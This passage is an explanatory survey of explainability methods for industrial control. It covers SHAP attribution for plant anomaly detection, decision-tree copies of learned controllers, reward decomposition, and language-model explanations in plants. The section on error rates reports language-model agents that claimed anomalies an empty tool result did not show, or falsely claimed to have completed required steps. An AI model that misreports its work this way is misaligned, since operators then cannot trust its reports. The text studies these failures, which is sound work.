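The sum covers every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output given only those inputs. The difference at the end is the change in output when *i* joins the group. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i* in a random order, which is always ½ with two sensors. For level, the formula gives ½(2 − 0) + ½(10 − 4) = 4.

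Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions. The scores add up to the total. Inputs that contribute equally to every group receive equal scores. An input that adds the same amount to every group receives exactly that amount. If two outputs are added together, so are their scores. These conditions make the division fair, but they don't require the scores to reflect what happened in the tank.

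### What it means for a sensor to be absent

Most models need a value for every input, so a sensor can't be left out the way a player can leave a game. "Level alone" therefore means the real level reading combined with an invented flow reading. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) describes several ways to invent one. The simplest is to use a fixed value, such as zero or the average, but a level of zero means an empty tank, not a missing sensor. Software can also draw readings from past records without regard to the rest of the plant, but this can produce combinations that never occur, such as a strong flow through a closed valve. A detector reacts to impossible combinations, so the resulting score partly measures the effect of the invented readings. A more realistic option is to draw only on past moments when the other readings were similar, but this is harder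 to compute.

The number of groups also doubles with every added input, and 44 inputs form more than 17 trillion groups. SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, usually estimates the values from a sample of groups.

Two other methods avoid the groups. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the scores. A saliency map uses the model's gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one input changed very slightly. It is quick to compute but requires access to the inside of the model, which a supplier may not provide.

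In *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, Fang and Blum (2026) studied an ideal case with the best possible classifier for every group of sensors, so no readings have to be made up for the sensors outside a group. They proved that if the sensors' readings are statistically independent, a sensor's Shapley value identifies a fault exactly as well as the classifier's output for that sensor alone, which takes far less computation. Shapley values can therefore help only when readings depend on one another. They found that Shapley values do help when two readings rise and fall together almost perfectly. They also claim that Shapley values do harm when one reading falls as the other rises, but this cannot be right, because reversing one sensor's scale makes the two readings rise and fall together without changing the information in the data.

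### A test on two water systems and a chemical process

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, NDSS security conference, 2024) tested how well attribution finds the right component in an industrial control system (ICS). The data came from recordings of two real water systems in Singapore, a small treatment plant called SWaT and a distribution network called WADI, and from a simulated chemical process. The data included 156 deliberate changes to sensor or actuator signals, each labeled with the component it affected.

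They trained five detectors. Two were statistical methods, AR and PASAD, which treat each signal separately. The other three were neural networks, a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM. Each network takes the last 50 readings of every signal, predicts the next ones, and raises an alarm if the total error is too large.

The simplest way to locate the problem is to pick the signal with the largest error. An earlier study found that this worked for eight out of ten events when a match among the top few signals counted as correct, but Fung and colleagues found much lower accuracy on their larger set. The table shows their results at the moment of the alarm. "Average position" is how far down the ranked list the right component appeared, where 0% is the top and random guessing would give about 50%.

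| Detector | Right component ranked first | Among the first ten | Average position, ranked by error | Average position, ranked by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 8% | 35% | 38% | – |
| PASAD | 18% | 47% | 30% | – |
| CNN | 39% | 68% | 19% | 22% |
| GRU | 30% | 72% | 14% | 19% |
| LSTM | 24% | 66% | 17% | 21% |

With the neural detectors, the signal with the largest error was the right one in only 24 to 39 percent of cases. On average, the right signal was 14 to 19 percent of the way down the ranking, so in a plant with 50 signals, an operator would typically check seven to ten before reaching it.

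Fung and colleagues then adapted eight attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, and kept the three that did best in a preliminary benchmark: SHAP, saliency maps and LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security software. None of the three beat the simple ranking by error with any neural detector. SHAP came closest, although the way they had to apply it may have hurt its results. SHAP explains a single number, so they used it on the prediction for the signal with the largest error. If that signal belonged to the wrong component, SHAP explained the wrong prediction.

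### Why the scores point to the wrong component

One reason is that a disturbance spreads before the detector reacts. In one SWaT event, a chemical sensor gave a false reading, but the error on that sensor was too small to set off the alarm. The rest of the plant responded to the false reading, and the alarm came more than 100 seconds later. By then many other signals had drifted from their predicted values, so the detector's error was spread across all of them.

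Early alarms cause the opposite problem. If the alarm comes ten seconds after the start, 40 of the 50 readings that the network uses are still normal, so an attribution method has only 10 abnormal readings to work with. Attribution generally worked best for alarms between 50 and 100 seconds after the start, but only 10 of the 103 events that the CNN detected set off the alarm in that period. Another 52 set it off sooner and 41 later.

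On/off actuators are a separate problem. Even with better timing, LEMNA ranked an affected on/off valve or pump 25 to 29 percent of the way down the list, compared with about 8 percent for sensors and 3 percent for actuators with a continuous range. Fung and colleagues think this is because the methods treat on/off signals as continuous. A saliency map measures the effect of a very small change in a signal, which has no physical meaning for a valve that can be open (1) or closed (0) but never at 1.01.

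### Better timing and combined scores

Fung and colleagues repeated the test with 50 readings that began exactly when the disturbance did. LEMNA's average position improved from about 24 percent to between 8 and 11 percent, which made it the best single method for all three neural detectors. LEMNA did almost as well on events that the detectors had missed completely, but ranking by error did much worse on them.

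An operator facing an alarm does not know when the disturbance began, so they cannot get these gains. An engineer can make more use of them the next morning by taking the readings from the plant's historian, the database that stores them, and trying several possible start times.

Fung and colleagues added the scores from the prediction error, the saliency map and LEMNA, with 2.5 times as much weight on the last two for actuators. This ensemble beat every individual method without requiring the start time. It worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, a delay that a slow process can tolerate.

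They also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems, most of them in security, to rate the usefulness of such lists from 1 to 5. A list of ten signals scored 4.3 if it left out the right one 5 percent of the time, 2.9 at 20 percent, and 1.6 at 40 percent. The ensemble's error rate on SWaT was roughly 20 percent, and that of ranking by error was roughly 40 percent. The ratings are only opinions about hypothetical lists, but they suggest that people might use the ensemble's list and would ignore one ranked by error.

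### Methods designed for time series

Ordinary SHAP treats every reading in a time window as a separate input and adds up the scores for each sensor afterwards. In Franco de la Peña and colleagues' detector for SWaT, this meant 690 inputs for 44 components. Their method, ShaTS, first groups the readings by component and then computes one Shapley value per group. It was faster than SHAP and much more accurate. For the 21 events that the detector recognised, ShaTS gave the top score to an affected component in 14 cases and to an affected stage of the plant in 19, compared with 6 and 8 for SHAP.

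Franco de la Peña and colleagues averaged ShaTS's scores over each whole event, so these figures do not show that it would have helped at the time of the alarm. The test was also easier than the one at NDSS. They trained the detector on labelled examples of abnormal behaviour, which plants rarely have. They also cut the recording into 1,000-second segments, trained on the first part of each and tested on the last, so the detector may have seen the beginning of an event before being tested on the end.

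The detailed results show that the problem with actuators remains. ShaTS was right in all nine events that affected only sensors, but in only two of the five that affected only actuators. In one of the three it got wrong, it picked a neighbouring valve in the same stage, which would still have sent the operator to the right part of the plant.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of invented readings. To test one sensor, the method searches records of normal operation for the three moments when the other signals were most similar to their current values. It then replaces the sensor's readings with those from the similar moments and measures how far the alarm score falls. For the tank, it would replace the low level with the level that normally accompanies a high inflow.

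Tests of the method on SWaT used detectors trained only on data from normal operation. The table shows the average share of affected components that appeared near the top of each list.

| Method | In the first three | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 6% | 14% |
| Four methods based on causal analysis | 0–29% | 30–46% |
| ShaTS | 39% | 60% |
| Conditional attribution | 54% | 69% |

This is a real improvement over SHAP, but almost half of the affected components still fell outside the first three places. Conditional attribution may also work less well once a disturbance has spread, because the rest of the plant may no longer resemble any normal moment. Mishra and colleagues also tried it on records from a working blast furnace with over 100 sensors, and report that it consistently identified the sensors whose data they had altered. But altering a recording does not make the furnace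 react, so this part of the test did not include the spread of a disturbance, which makes real events difficult to trace.

Results can also differ greatly between plants. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, averaged scores over the 50 readings after each alarm, which an operator could do in practice. On WADI, SHAP ranked the right component first 71 percent of the time for events that affected a single signal. On SWaT, it did so 6 percent of the time across all events. Their own method, which also scores pairs of signals, reached only 7 percent on SWaT. It did better than SHAP on events that affected several signals at once (25 percent against 10), but there were only eight of these. A plant that wants to rely on attribution would have to measure the accuracy on its own equipment.

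### What the model used and what happened in the plant

All these tests compare attribution scores with the component that was actually affected, but attribution methods estimate which inputs the model's output depended on. Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Graphs to Gradients* that many explanation methods describe a trained model, not the system that produced its data.

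Attribution scores can explain an alarm exactly without locating its cause. Suppose the water tank has a leak. The level is low because water is escaping, and the inflow is high because the plant is trying to refill the tank. The Shapley values of 6 for flow and 4 for level account exactly for the detector's alarm. But both sensors are working perfectly, and an operator who reads the scores as a ranking of likely faults will send a technician to test the flow meter while the tank continues to empty. The leak cannot receive a score because no sensor measures it. Shapley values must add up to the total, so an unmeasured cause's share always goes to the sensors that register its effects.

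A more faithful method would not solve this, because a perfect account of a detector that relies on symptoms would rank the symptoms first. Accuracy in the SWaT tests, whether low or high, is therefore not proof of how well the scores describe the detectors.

The usefulness of attribution scores depends on whether the operator wants to know why the controller acted or what is happening in the plant. On the distillation tower, if the scores correctly singled out the waste-heat thermometer, the operator would know why the controller had moved the steam valve, but not whether the reading was right. When an alarm goes off, the operator usually wants to know only what is happening in the plant, so the scores are at best a place to start looking.

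### What causal models add

A causal model records which variables directly affect which others, usually as arrows in a diagram. For the tank, arrows would run from inflow and leakage to level. Each variable also has an equation that predicts it from its direct causes. If the level is lower than the inflow predicts, something else must be acting on the tank, so the search starts at the tank instead of the flow meter. The model can also predict the effect of an intervention, such as closing the inlet valve. Attribution cannot do this, because changing a detector's input does not change the plant.

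Finding the causal arrows is difficult. Experts can draw them, but *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) notes that an earlier causal method for water treatment relied so heavily on expert knowledge that it would be hard to extend to complex systems.

Learning the arrows from data is also hard because they form a circle in a control loop, where the level affects the inflow through the controller and the inflow affects the level. Evangelatos and colleagues argue that in systems with loops and unmeasured variables, records of normal operation are often not enough to recover the arrows. The four causal methods that Mishra and colleagues tested did poorly, which is consistent with this, although three of them were built for computer services rather than physical plants.

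Evangelatos and colleagues therefore link related variables without giving the links a direction. Their model assigns every state of the plant an "energy", which is low for normal combinations of readings and high for abnormal ones. A variable's score depends on how much changing it alters the energy. They report identifying root causes almost perfectly on SWaT, far better than the other results on the same plant, so a comparison on identical events would be valuable. But an operator cannot tell from a link without a direction whether the level disturbed the inflow or the inflow disturbed the level.

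Another approach takes the links from the detector itself. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose attention weights control how much each signal influences the prediction for another. It raised alarms for 20 of SWaT's 41 events. In 15 of these it listed an affected component, and in 12 its strongest links at least partly matched known causes and effects in the plant. When a disturbance spread, the detector often missed the true source. In one event, a problem with a pressure sensor in the third stage led to an alarm several minutes later through a flow meter in the sixth.

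The attention weights also linked pumps and valves that behaved alike, even when they were far apart and had no effect on each other. Koistinen and colleagues removed many of these false links by giving the detector a rough map of which components belong to which stage. But the map could also remove real connections between distant stages.

A plant's piping drawings and control code are a much better guide to causes than attribution scores. Huuskonen's Lepo prototype searched backwards through the drawings and code to find out why a pump had stopped. An operator could use attribution scores to choose a starting point on a drawing and then trace the possible causes upstream.

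## Making learned controllers readable

Attribution leaves a learned model as it is and scores its inputs afterwards. Engineers can instead give the controller a readable form, or train it to keep separate accounts of what each action should achieve. One common readable form is a decision tree, which sorts each situation by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether waste heat is above 90°C. Each path ends at a leaf, which holds an action. To find out why a valve moved, an engineer follows the path that led to that action.

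### Copying a network into a tree

A tree has sharp cut-offs instead of a network's finely adjustable numbers, so it is much harder to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried one such method on a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart. After 200,000 practice runs, the tree had reached only about half the maximum score. Their own method, VIPER, trains a network first and then fits a tree that imitates it:

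1. Run the network in a simulator and record each state together with the action the network chose.
2. Give each state a weight that reflects how much a wrong action would cost there.
3. Draw a training set from the record, with heavily weighted states appearing more often, and fit a tree to it.
4. Run the tree in the simulator, record the states it reaches, and add them to the record with the action the network would have chosen in each.
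5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the tree that performs best in tests.

The weight of a state *s* is:

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated total of future rewards if the controller takes action *a* now and follows the network afterwards. *V*(*s*) is the same total if it follows the network from the start, and the minimum is taken over all actions. Suppose that on a quiet night on the distillation tower, the network's choice is worth 100 points and the worst valve move is worth 98, so the weight is 2. During a pressure surge, the values might be 100 and 40, so the weight is 60 and the state is 30 times as likely to enter the training set. Step 4 is needed because the tree's small errors lead it into states the network would never have reached, and it has to learn what to do there too.

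On the video game Pong, VIPER's tree matched the network's perfect score with 769 nodes, counting both tests and leaves. An older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. For balancing the pole on the cart, a tree with one test and two leaves was enough.

Engineers can also repair a readable controller one fault at a time, which is very hard with a network. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified version of Pong, then used software to check whether the tree could ever lose. The software found a case where the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth, and the ball could get past it. They added one test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region, ran the check again and proved that the controller never loses. The original network did not have this fault, so the copying had introduced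 it, but they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

Trees are often larger than they need to be. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, cut back a finished tree. Their most successful method removes the branches that the controller uses least and restores any whose removal lowers the score too far. On a simulated moon landing, it cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average score fell from about 237 to 206. Plant operators would need to use this method carefully, because the branches for emergencies are among the least used. If the test runs contain no emergencies, removing those branches would not lower the score, so the method would not restore them.

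### Why high agreement can mislead

Counting how often a copy chooses the same action as the original can be a misleading way to judge it, because rare states barely affect the total. Suppose engineers have 10,000 logged states from the tower, of which 100 are upsets, when a disturbance has pushed the process well away from normal. A tree that matches the network in 99 percent of the normal states but only 40 percent of the upsets has 9,801 + 40 = 9,841 matches, or 98.4 percent overall. Another tree that matches it in 98 percent of the normal states and 95 percent of the upsets scores lower, at 98.0 percent, although it is a far better copy during upsets.

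Bastani and colleagues proved that such a ranking can place a worse controller above a better one. Their example is a corridor with a large reward down a side turning near the left end and a slightly smaller reward at the right end. The best policy goes left and takes the turning. A policy that always goes left matches the best policy everywhere except at the turning, but it misses the reward and earns nothing. One that always goes right differs from the best policy almost everywhere, yet earns nearly as much.

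How much the disagreement matters depends on how the tree is used. If the network runs the tower and the tree only explains it, the tree is a surrogate model, a simpler, readable model that imitates a complex one. In 60 of the 100 upsets, the operator would see reasons for an action the network did not take. Even when the actions match, the reasons may differ, as with an outdated explanation model.

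If the tree itself runs the tower, the tests on its path are the real reasons for every valve movement, even when the network would have done something else. The tree may still control the tower badly during upsets, but engineers can check this by simulating upsets and measuring the results. They can also read the branch that covers an upset before it happens.

### Trees for batteries and heat pumps

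Replacing a network with a tree can greatly reduce performance, as Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*. They used records from an office building in Karlsruhe with solar panels and a battery to train networks to decide when to charge and discharge the battery. The networks' inputs were measurements, weather, electricity prices and short-term forecasts. They then fitted a tree with up to five tests per path to the best network's actions. On a measure of profit where the existing control system scored 0, the network scored 568 and the tree 29.

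Part of this loss may come from limiting the tree to charging, discharging or doing nothing, while the network could set any current between −60 and +60 amperes. Butt and colleagues conclude that the tree cannot replace the network but could replace the existing control system. The evidence for replacing the existing system is weak, because the tree's 29-point lead over it comes from a test on only about a fifth of one summer's data.

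The tree only partly explains the network, because it omits most of what earns the profit. It shows some of the network's behavior, such as discharging the battery when it is more than 90 percent full. The tree also tests humidity, which an engineer would probably question. When Butt and colleagues trained a network without humidity, its score fell to about 33. Leaving out the building's current electricity demand instead raised the score slightly, to 591. Humidity may carry useful information about the weather, or scores may vary a lot between training runs.

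Trees did better on a simpler task. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) simulated a heat pump with five power settings. Its controller needed only the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature. Earlier methods grew every branch to the same depth. Theirs extends only the branch where the tree differs most from the network, so it doesn't waste tests on easy decisions. They compared trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests. With enough tests, the uneven trees came closer to the network's performance than full trees of the same size.

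Neither group asked engineers or building operators to use the trees. Van Puyvelde and colleagues assume that trees with fewer nodes are easier to read. Ringer and Tokic, who count leaves, say that only user studies can settle whether this is true. The earlier noughts-and-crosses experiment, in which readable rules made some players worse, is a good reason not to assume it.

### Learning a readable form directly

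A small tree that copies a large network may spend some of its few tests on details that hardly affect the result. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) therefore optimises the tree directly, and argues that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best balance between size and performance.

Another option is to put formulas at the leaves, so that each leaf covers a range of situations. Mitrai (2025), in *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, did this for a simulated chemical reactor in which a controller adjusts the inflow to hold a concentration steady. Mitrai started from model predictive control, an established method that uses a model of the process to work out the best next moves at every step. Mitrai solved the control problem for 50 different concentrations and used an optimisation program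 to find the tree's tests and formulas together.

The result has three tests and four formulas. Its total deviation from the target was only 1.9 percent higher than that of model predictive control, while a tree with straight-line formulas deviated 89 percent more. It also took nearly 2,800 times less computing time. But the formulas are not easy to understand. When the concentration *x* is 0.69 or higher, the inflow in litres per minute is:

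*F* = 71.983 + 1.088*eˣ* − 0.407*x*²*eˣ* + 0.421*x e*^(1/*x*)

For every concentration in the range that Mitrai used, this formula gives almost exactly 75, so the rule amounts to "set the inflow to 75". Mitrai notes that the correct answer in that range is a constant. The program produced the longer version partly because many formulas fit equally well. A plant engineer could check the formula with a calculator but probably wouldn't see what it means by reading it. The reactor's controller also had only one measurement to respond to, and a formula for a tower with dozens of measurements would be much harder to follow.

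### Splitting the reward into named parts

An explanation can also come from the goals the controller was trained on, if training does not merge them into a single score. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts of the reward separate, so that the controller learns one estimate of future reward for each part *c*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*_c(*s*, *a*)

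The controller still chooses the action with the highest total, but anyone can now compare two actions part by part. The table uses invented numbers for the tower at ten past three.

| Part of the reward | Cut steam to 15% | Keep steam at 40% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level stability | 52 | 50 | +2 |
| Heat recovery | 40 | 28 | +12 |
| Purity | 61 | 66 | −5 |
| Valve wear | −3 | 0 | −3 |
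| Total | 150 | 144 | +6 |

Cutting the steam wins by 6 points. With ten or more parts, the full list would be too long for an operator, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it. They add up the disadvantages, here 5 + 3 = 8, and look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. Heat recovery, at 12, is enough by itself. They then add just enough disadvantages to show why every advantage on the short list is needed. Here, the largest disadvantage, purity, is enough. The operator could read: "Steam cut to use more waste heat, with some loss of purity."

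Unlike a decision tree, this explanation gives the purpose of the action but not the reading that prompted it. The numbers are also only predictions. If the waste-heat thermometer is failing, the explanation will still list the 12 points, even though they will never arrive. The method can report only the parts that designers put into the reward, so if they forgot valve wear, no explanation will mention it.

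The estimates also have to be learned together. If each were learned separately, the heat-recovery estimate would be based on the controller pursuing only heat recovery from then on, and the purity estimate on it pursuing only purity, but the controller cannot do both. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an existing method with this flaw on a simple grid game. The agent stopped next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall because its estimates wrongly included both the treasure and gold it could collect later. To fix this, the researchers find the best action overall and then update every estimate on the assumption that the controller will take it. They proved that the estimates become correct when they are stored in a table, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

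So far, the method has mainly helped designers. On a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that a successful controller was responding almost entirely to the small bonuses that guide learning, such as points for being near the landing pad, and hardly at all to the reward for not crashing. The total score would not have revealed this. They also found large positive estimates for parts of the reward that could only be penalties, which led them to an error in training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic methods, a broad family of training algorithms, so that designers can use it to work out why training has failed.

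*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) points out that a breakdown by part does not tell the operator when each gain or loss will come. On the tower, it matters whether the loss of purity comes within ten minutes or after the operator's shift. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) predict the outcomes of an action at each future step.

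*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined both kinds of breakdown on a simulated process in which two pumps feed four connected tanks. The controller has to hold the levels in the two lower tanks at their targets without changing the pumps abruptly. By running the controller forward in the simulator and splitting the reward, the researchers found that it first corrected the second tank and only later improved both. At one point, the level in the first tank briefly moved away from its target, which looks like a mistake. When they simulated the opposite pump movements, the first tank improved at once, but the second tank's level moved further from its target and overall control was worse. An operator could use such a comparison to tell a deliberate trade-off from a malfunction, but this requires an accurate simulator.

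### Learning only part of the controller

Engineers can also keep a conventional controller and let a network learn only a correction to it:

*u* = *u*_known + *δ*, with |*δ*| ≤ *δ*_max

Suppose a written formula sets the tower's steam valve to 38 percent, and the network, which can adjust that setting by at most 5 points in either direction, subtracts 3. An engineer can explain the 38 but not the 3, though the limit guarantees that the valve stays between 33 and 43 percent. The limit also means that the network can improve on the formula only within that range, so it could not have made the sudden cut from 40 to 15 percent unless the formula had already made most of it.

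The same idea works with a physical model. An energy balance can predict the temperature in the tower, while a network learns only the gap between the prediction and the measurement. A correction that grows over several months would suggest a change in the plant, such as dirt building up in a heat exchanger.

In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) also kept a conventional controller, but placed it inside the learned policy. The network continually adjusts the three settings of a PID controller, and the ordinary PID formula moves the valve. In simulated chemical reactors, this controller followed its targets better than either a PID controller with fixed settings or a network that controlled the reactor directly, especially for targets outside the training range. It also handled disturbances that had not occurred in training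 better. An engineer can read the three settings at any moment and knows what each one does, but cannot see why the network changed them.

The recipe method mentioned earlier, from *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, gives the network a similar job. Its test case is a simulated industrial reactor that makes a polymer in batches. The recipe has three phases and 14 adjustable numbers, such as how quickly to increase the feed and how full the reactor should be when the next phase begins. With learned numbers, batches finished more than an hour sooner on average than with a manually tuned recipe, and none of the 50 test batches broke a safety or quality limit. With direct reinforcement learning, only 58 of the 288 trained versions completed every batch, and the best of them was slower than the manual recipe and broke a limit in 1.5 percent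 of states.

A recipe also shows the operator what is coming: when a phase begins, the operator can see its target temperature and the condition that will end it. A network that directly controls the valves outputs only the next move. When a network chooses the numbers in a recipe, its reasons remain hidden, but there are only 14 numbers, and an experienced engineer can judge whether each is sensible.

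### The dispute over interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that where mistakes are serious, designers should use a model that people can understand instead of building an opaque one and explaining it afterwards. Rudin warns that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause great harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position and doubts that an opaque model is ever necessary for such decisions. It adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

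The surrogate tree for the tower supports this argument. Its explanations were wrong in most upsets, and a surrogate that matched the network everywhere might be too complicated to read. A readable controller avoids the problem because there is no separate explanation that could be wrong.

Readable controllers perform worse on some tasks, but readability does not always reduce performance. The battery tree lost about 95 percent of the network's gain. On half-cheetah, a benchmark in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, Ringer and Tokic's unpruned tree scored 5,023, compared with 8,898 for its network. Both trees were copies of networks, with strict limits on their size, whereas Rudin proposes designing an interpretable model from the start. In both reactor studies that built learning into a conventional controller, the more readable design also performed better than direct reinforcement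 learning, though neither design was fully readable and both were tested in simulation.

Another reply is that large trees are unreadable. Bastani and colleagues' tree for half-cheetah kept 96 percent of its network's score but needed 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to take in. How much this matters depends on who is asking. An operator who wants to know why a valve moved needs only one path, and even VIPER's largest Pong trees had at most 16 tests on a path. A designer who wants to know how the controller behaves in every season needs the whole tree. Software can help, because it can check a large tree much faster than it can check a network. On Pong, Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs could change before the controller's action changed. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network, four of the five states took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and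 the fifth had not finished after an hour.

The objection about images is harder to answer. A tree that tested the brightness of individual pixels would be explicit but meaningless to a person. VIPER's Pong tree avoided this by using the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, extracted from the screen by other software. Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to require such inputs in safety-critical systems. Rudin includes computer vision among the areas where interpretable models could replace opaque ones, but for a camera that inspects welds or guides a robot, engineers may still need a network to turn the picture into named quantities. A tree could then make the decision, but it would depend on a vision network, as the waste-store rover does.

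Most process plants already measure named quantities such as temperatures, flows and levels, so the objection about images applies much less to them. Their engineers could train a readable controller and an opaque one on the same simulator, include plenty of upsets, and compare the results. There is little reason to accept the opaque controller if it saves only slightly more steam. If it saves much more, the engineers at least know how much extra steam the plant would use with the readable one.

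## Explanations written by language models

A language model, the type of program behind chatbots, can produce two kinds of explanation in a plant. It can use logs, alarms and manuals to explain what another system did, for example by telling the night operator why the distillation tower's controller closed the steam valve. It can also make a decision itself, such as that a message on the plant's network is part of an attack, and then give its reasons. Engineers can check the first kind of explanation against the other system's records. They have to test the second kind by experiment, because a language model keeps no readable record of how it reached its decision.

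### From the event record to a sentence

A language model that describes another system is usually part of a four-step process. First, software collects a record of the event, as in the Monitor stage of MAB-EX. It then searches the plant's manuals, drawings and past reports for relevant passages, a step called retrieval. The language model uses the record and the passages to write an explanation. The operator sees the explanation only if it passes a final check.

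For example, the tower's record for ten past three shows an eight-degree rise in the waste-heat temperature reading and a cut in steam to 15 percent. Retrieval adds a passage from the manual explaining that the waste liquid gets hotter when the neighbouring unit raises its output, and that using it saves steam. The model then writes: "The neighbouring unit raised its output and warmed the waste liquid, so the controller cut the steam to save energy."

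This explanation is fluent and agrees with the manual, but the record supports only the cut in steam. The record contains nothing about the neighbouring unit's output. The model turned a general statement about what warms the liquid into an event of that night. It also treated the temperature reading as correct and gave the controller a motive that nobody had recorded.

Retrieval can also miss relevant information. *From Detection to Action* (2026), which links fault detection to corrective actions in process plants, notes that text search alone often misses the relationships needed to work out what to do. A search for "steam valve" might find the valve's data sheet but not the drawing that shows which thermometer feeds its controller. The paper proposes storing equipment, control logic and faults as a network of linked items and following the links, but somebody then has to keep that network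 up to date.

### Error rates in industrial tests

Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, found a real case much like the invented one above. They examined teams of language-model agents that answer questions about industrial equipment. One question was whether a chiller's cooling-water flow had shown any anomalies in a particular week. The anomaly-detection tool returned an empty result, but the agent that wrote the summary reported anomalies.

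Human reviewers found at least one such "hallucination" in 153 of 224 runs, or 68 percent. The rate ranged from 52 to 81 percent across six models. Because the definition is broad, these rates do not measure the share of false sentences. The most common type was procedural, such as skipping a required step or falsely claiming to have completed it.

A language model that checked the same runs agreed with the reviewers 79 percent of the time about whether a run contained a hallucination. It was much worse at finding subtle errors. Among the runs that both had flagged, it identified only 4 of 19 cases of faulty logic and 3 of 13 references to things that had never appeared in the run. Whether the agents had verified their result was a simpler sign that worked well. Hallucinations appeared in 6 percent of the runs with a verified result and 91 percent of the others.

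Other industrial tests measure less of the process. Kim and colleagues' system, TalkToAgent, explains a learned controller of four connected tanks. They asked it 90 questions and checked whether it chose the right explanation method. The best model did so 97.5 percent of the time and the smallest 88.7 percent. But they judged the finished explanations only by reading examples, so there is no error rate for the text that an operator would see. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a prototype that looks up past cases before raising an alarm about a machine. It raised one false and one redundant alarm in 20 tests on mostly healthy signals, and its alarms on known faults were meaningful 75 percent of the time. The number of false alarms would increase if it ran for longer on healthy machines.

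A language model can also make a diagnosis less accurate. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, data from a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. Each model sorted 150 runs into six classes, first from the process data alone and later with the answer of a conventional classifier added. On average, the models were right 64.7 percent of the time without the classifier's answer and 77.4 percent with it. The classifier by itself was right 83.3 percent of the time.

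The models failed to correct their own wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones for the classifier's wrong answers. In 295 cases the classifier was right and the model's first answer was wrong, and the models failed to correct 140 of them. In the 99 cases where only the model had been right, it switched to the classifier's wrong answer 15 times. The prompt described the classifier's answer as a prior expectation, not physical evidence, which may have led the models to discount it, but the deficit remained with other prompts. Choosing the better answer every time would have given 92.8 percent accuracy. The models' answers could therefore improve on the classifier's, but this way of combining them loses most of that benefit.

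The final check has the same weakness if another language model performs it. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a reactor and distillation column with 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stop the plant if nobody acts. Language models proposed corrective actions, and different checkers approved or rejected them. With the smallest model, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios without a checker, 7 with fixed rules as the checker, and 15 with a language model as the checker. The test covered actions, not explanations, but it is a good reason to use fixed rules wherever they can check the facts.

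### Letting a formal method supply the cause

Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, separates finding the cause from describing it. Conventional statistical detectors decide whether an unusual reading comes from a real change in the process, a faulty instrument or corruption of the data on its way to the screen. They can also leave the cause undetermined. This is close to the night operator's question about the waste-heat thermometer. The language model then writes two or three sentences about the decision, and software accepts them only if they pass six rules:

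- The output has the required format.
- It names the cause that the detectors chose.
- Every number in it matches a number in the record.
- The check it recommends is on a list of checks for that cause.
- It does not assert a different cause.
- It has no more than 80 words.

The rule about numbers allows for rounding. A number *x* written with *d* decimal places passes if the record contains a number *a* such that:

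|*x* − *a*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

If the recorded rise were 7.9 degrees, "8 degrees" would pass but "9 degrees" would fail. If the text breaks any rule, the operator instead sees a fixed template filled in from the record.

Klymenko tested four small models on 260 simulated incidents, running one of the models through two software frameworks, which gave 1,300 explanations. All but four passed, and those four failed only because a closing bracket was missing. Klymenko also asked the models to find the cause of each incident themselves, from either the detectors' evidence or the raw readings. The detectors were right in 90 percent of the incidents.

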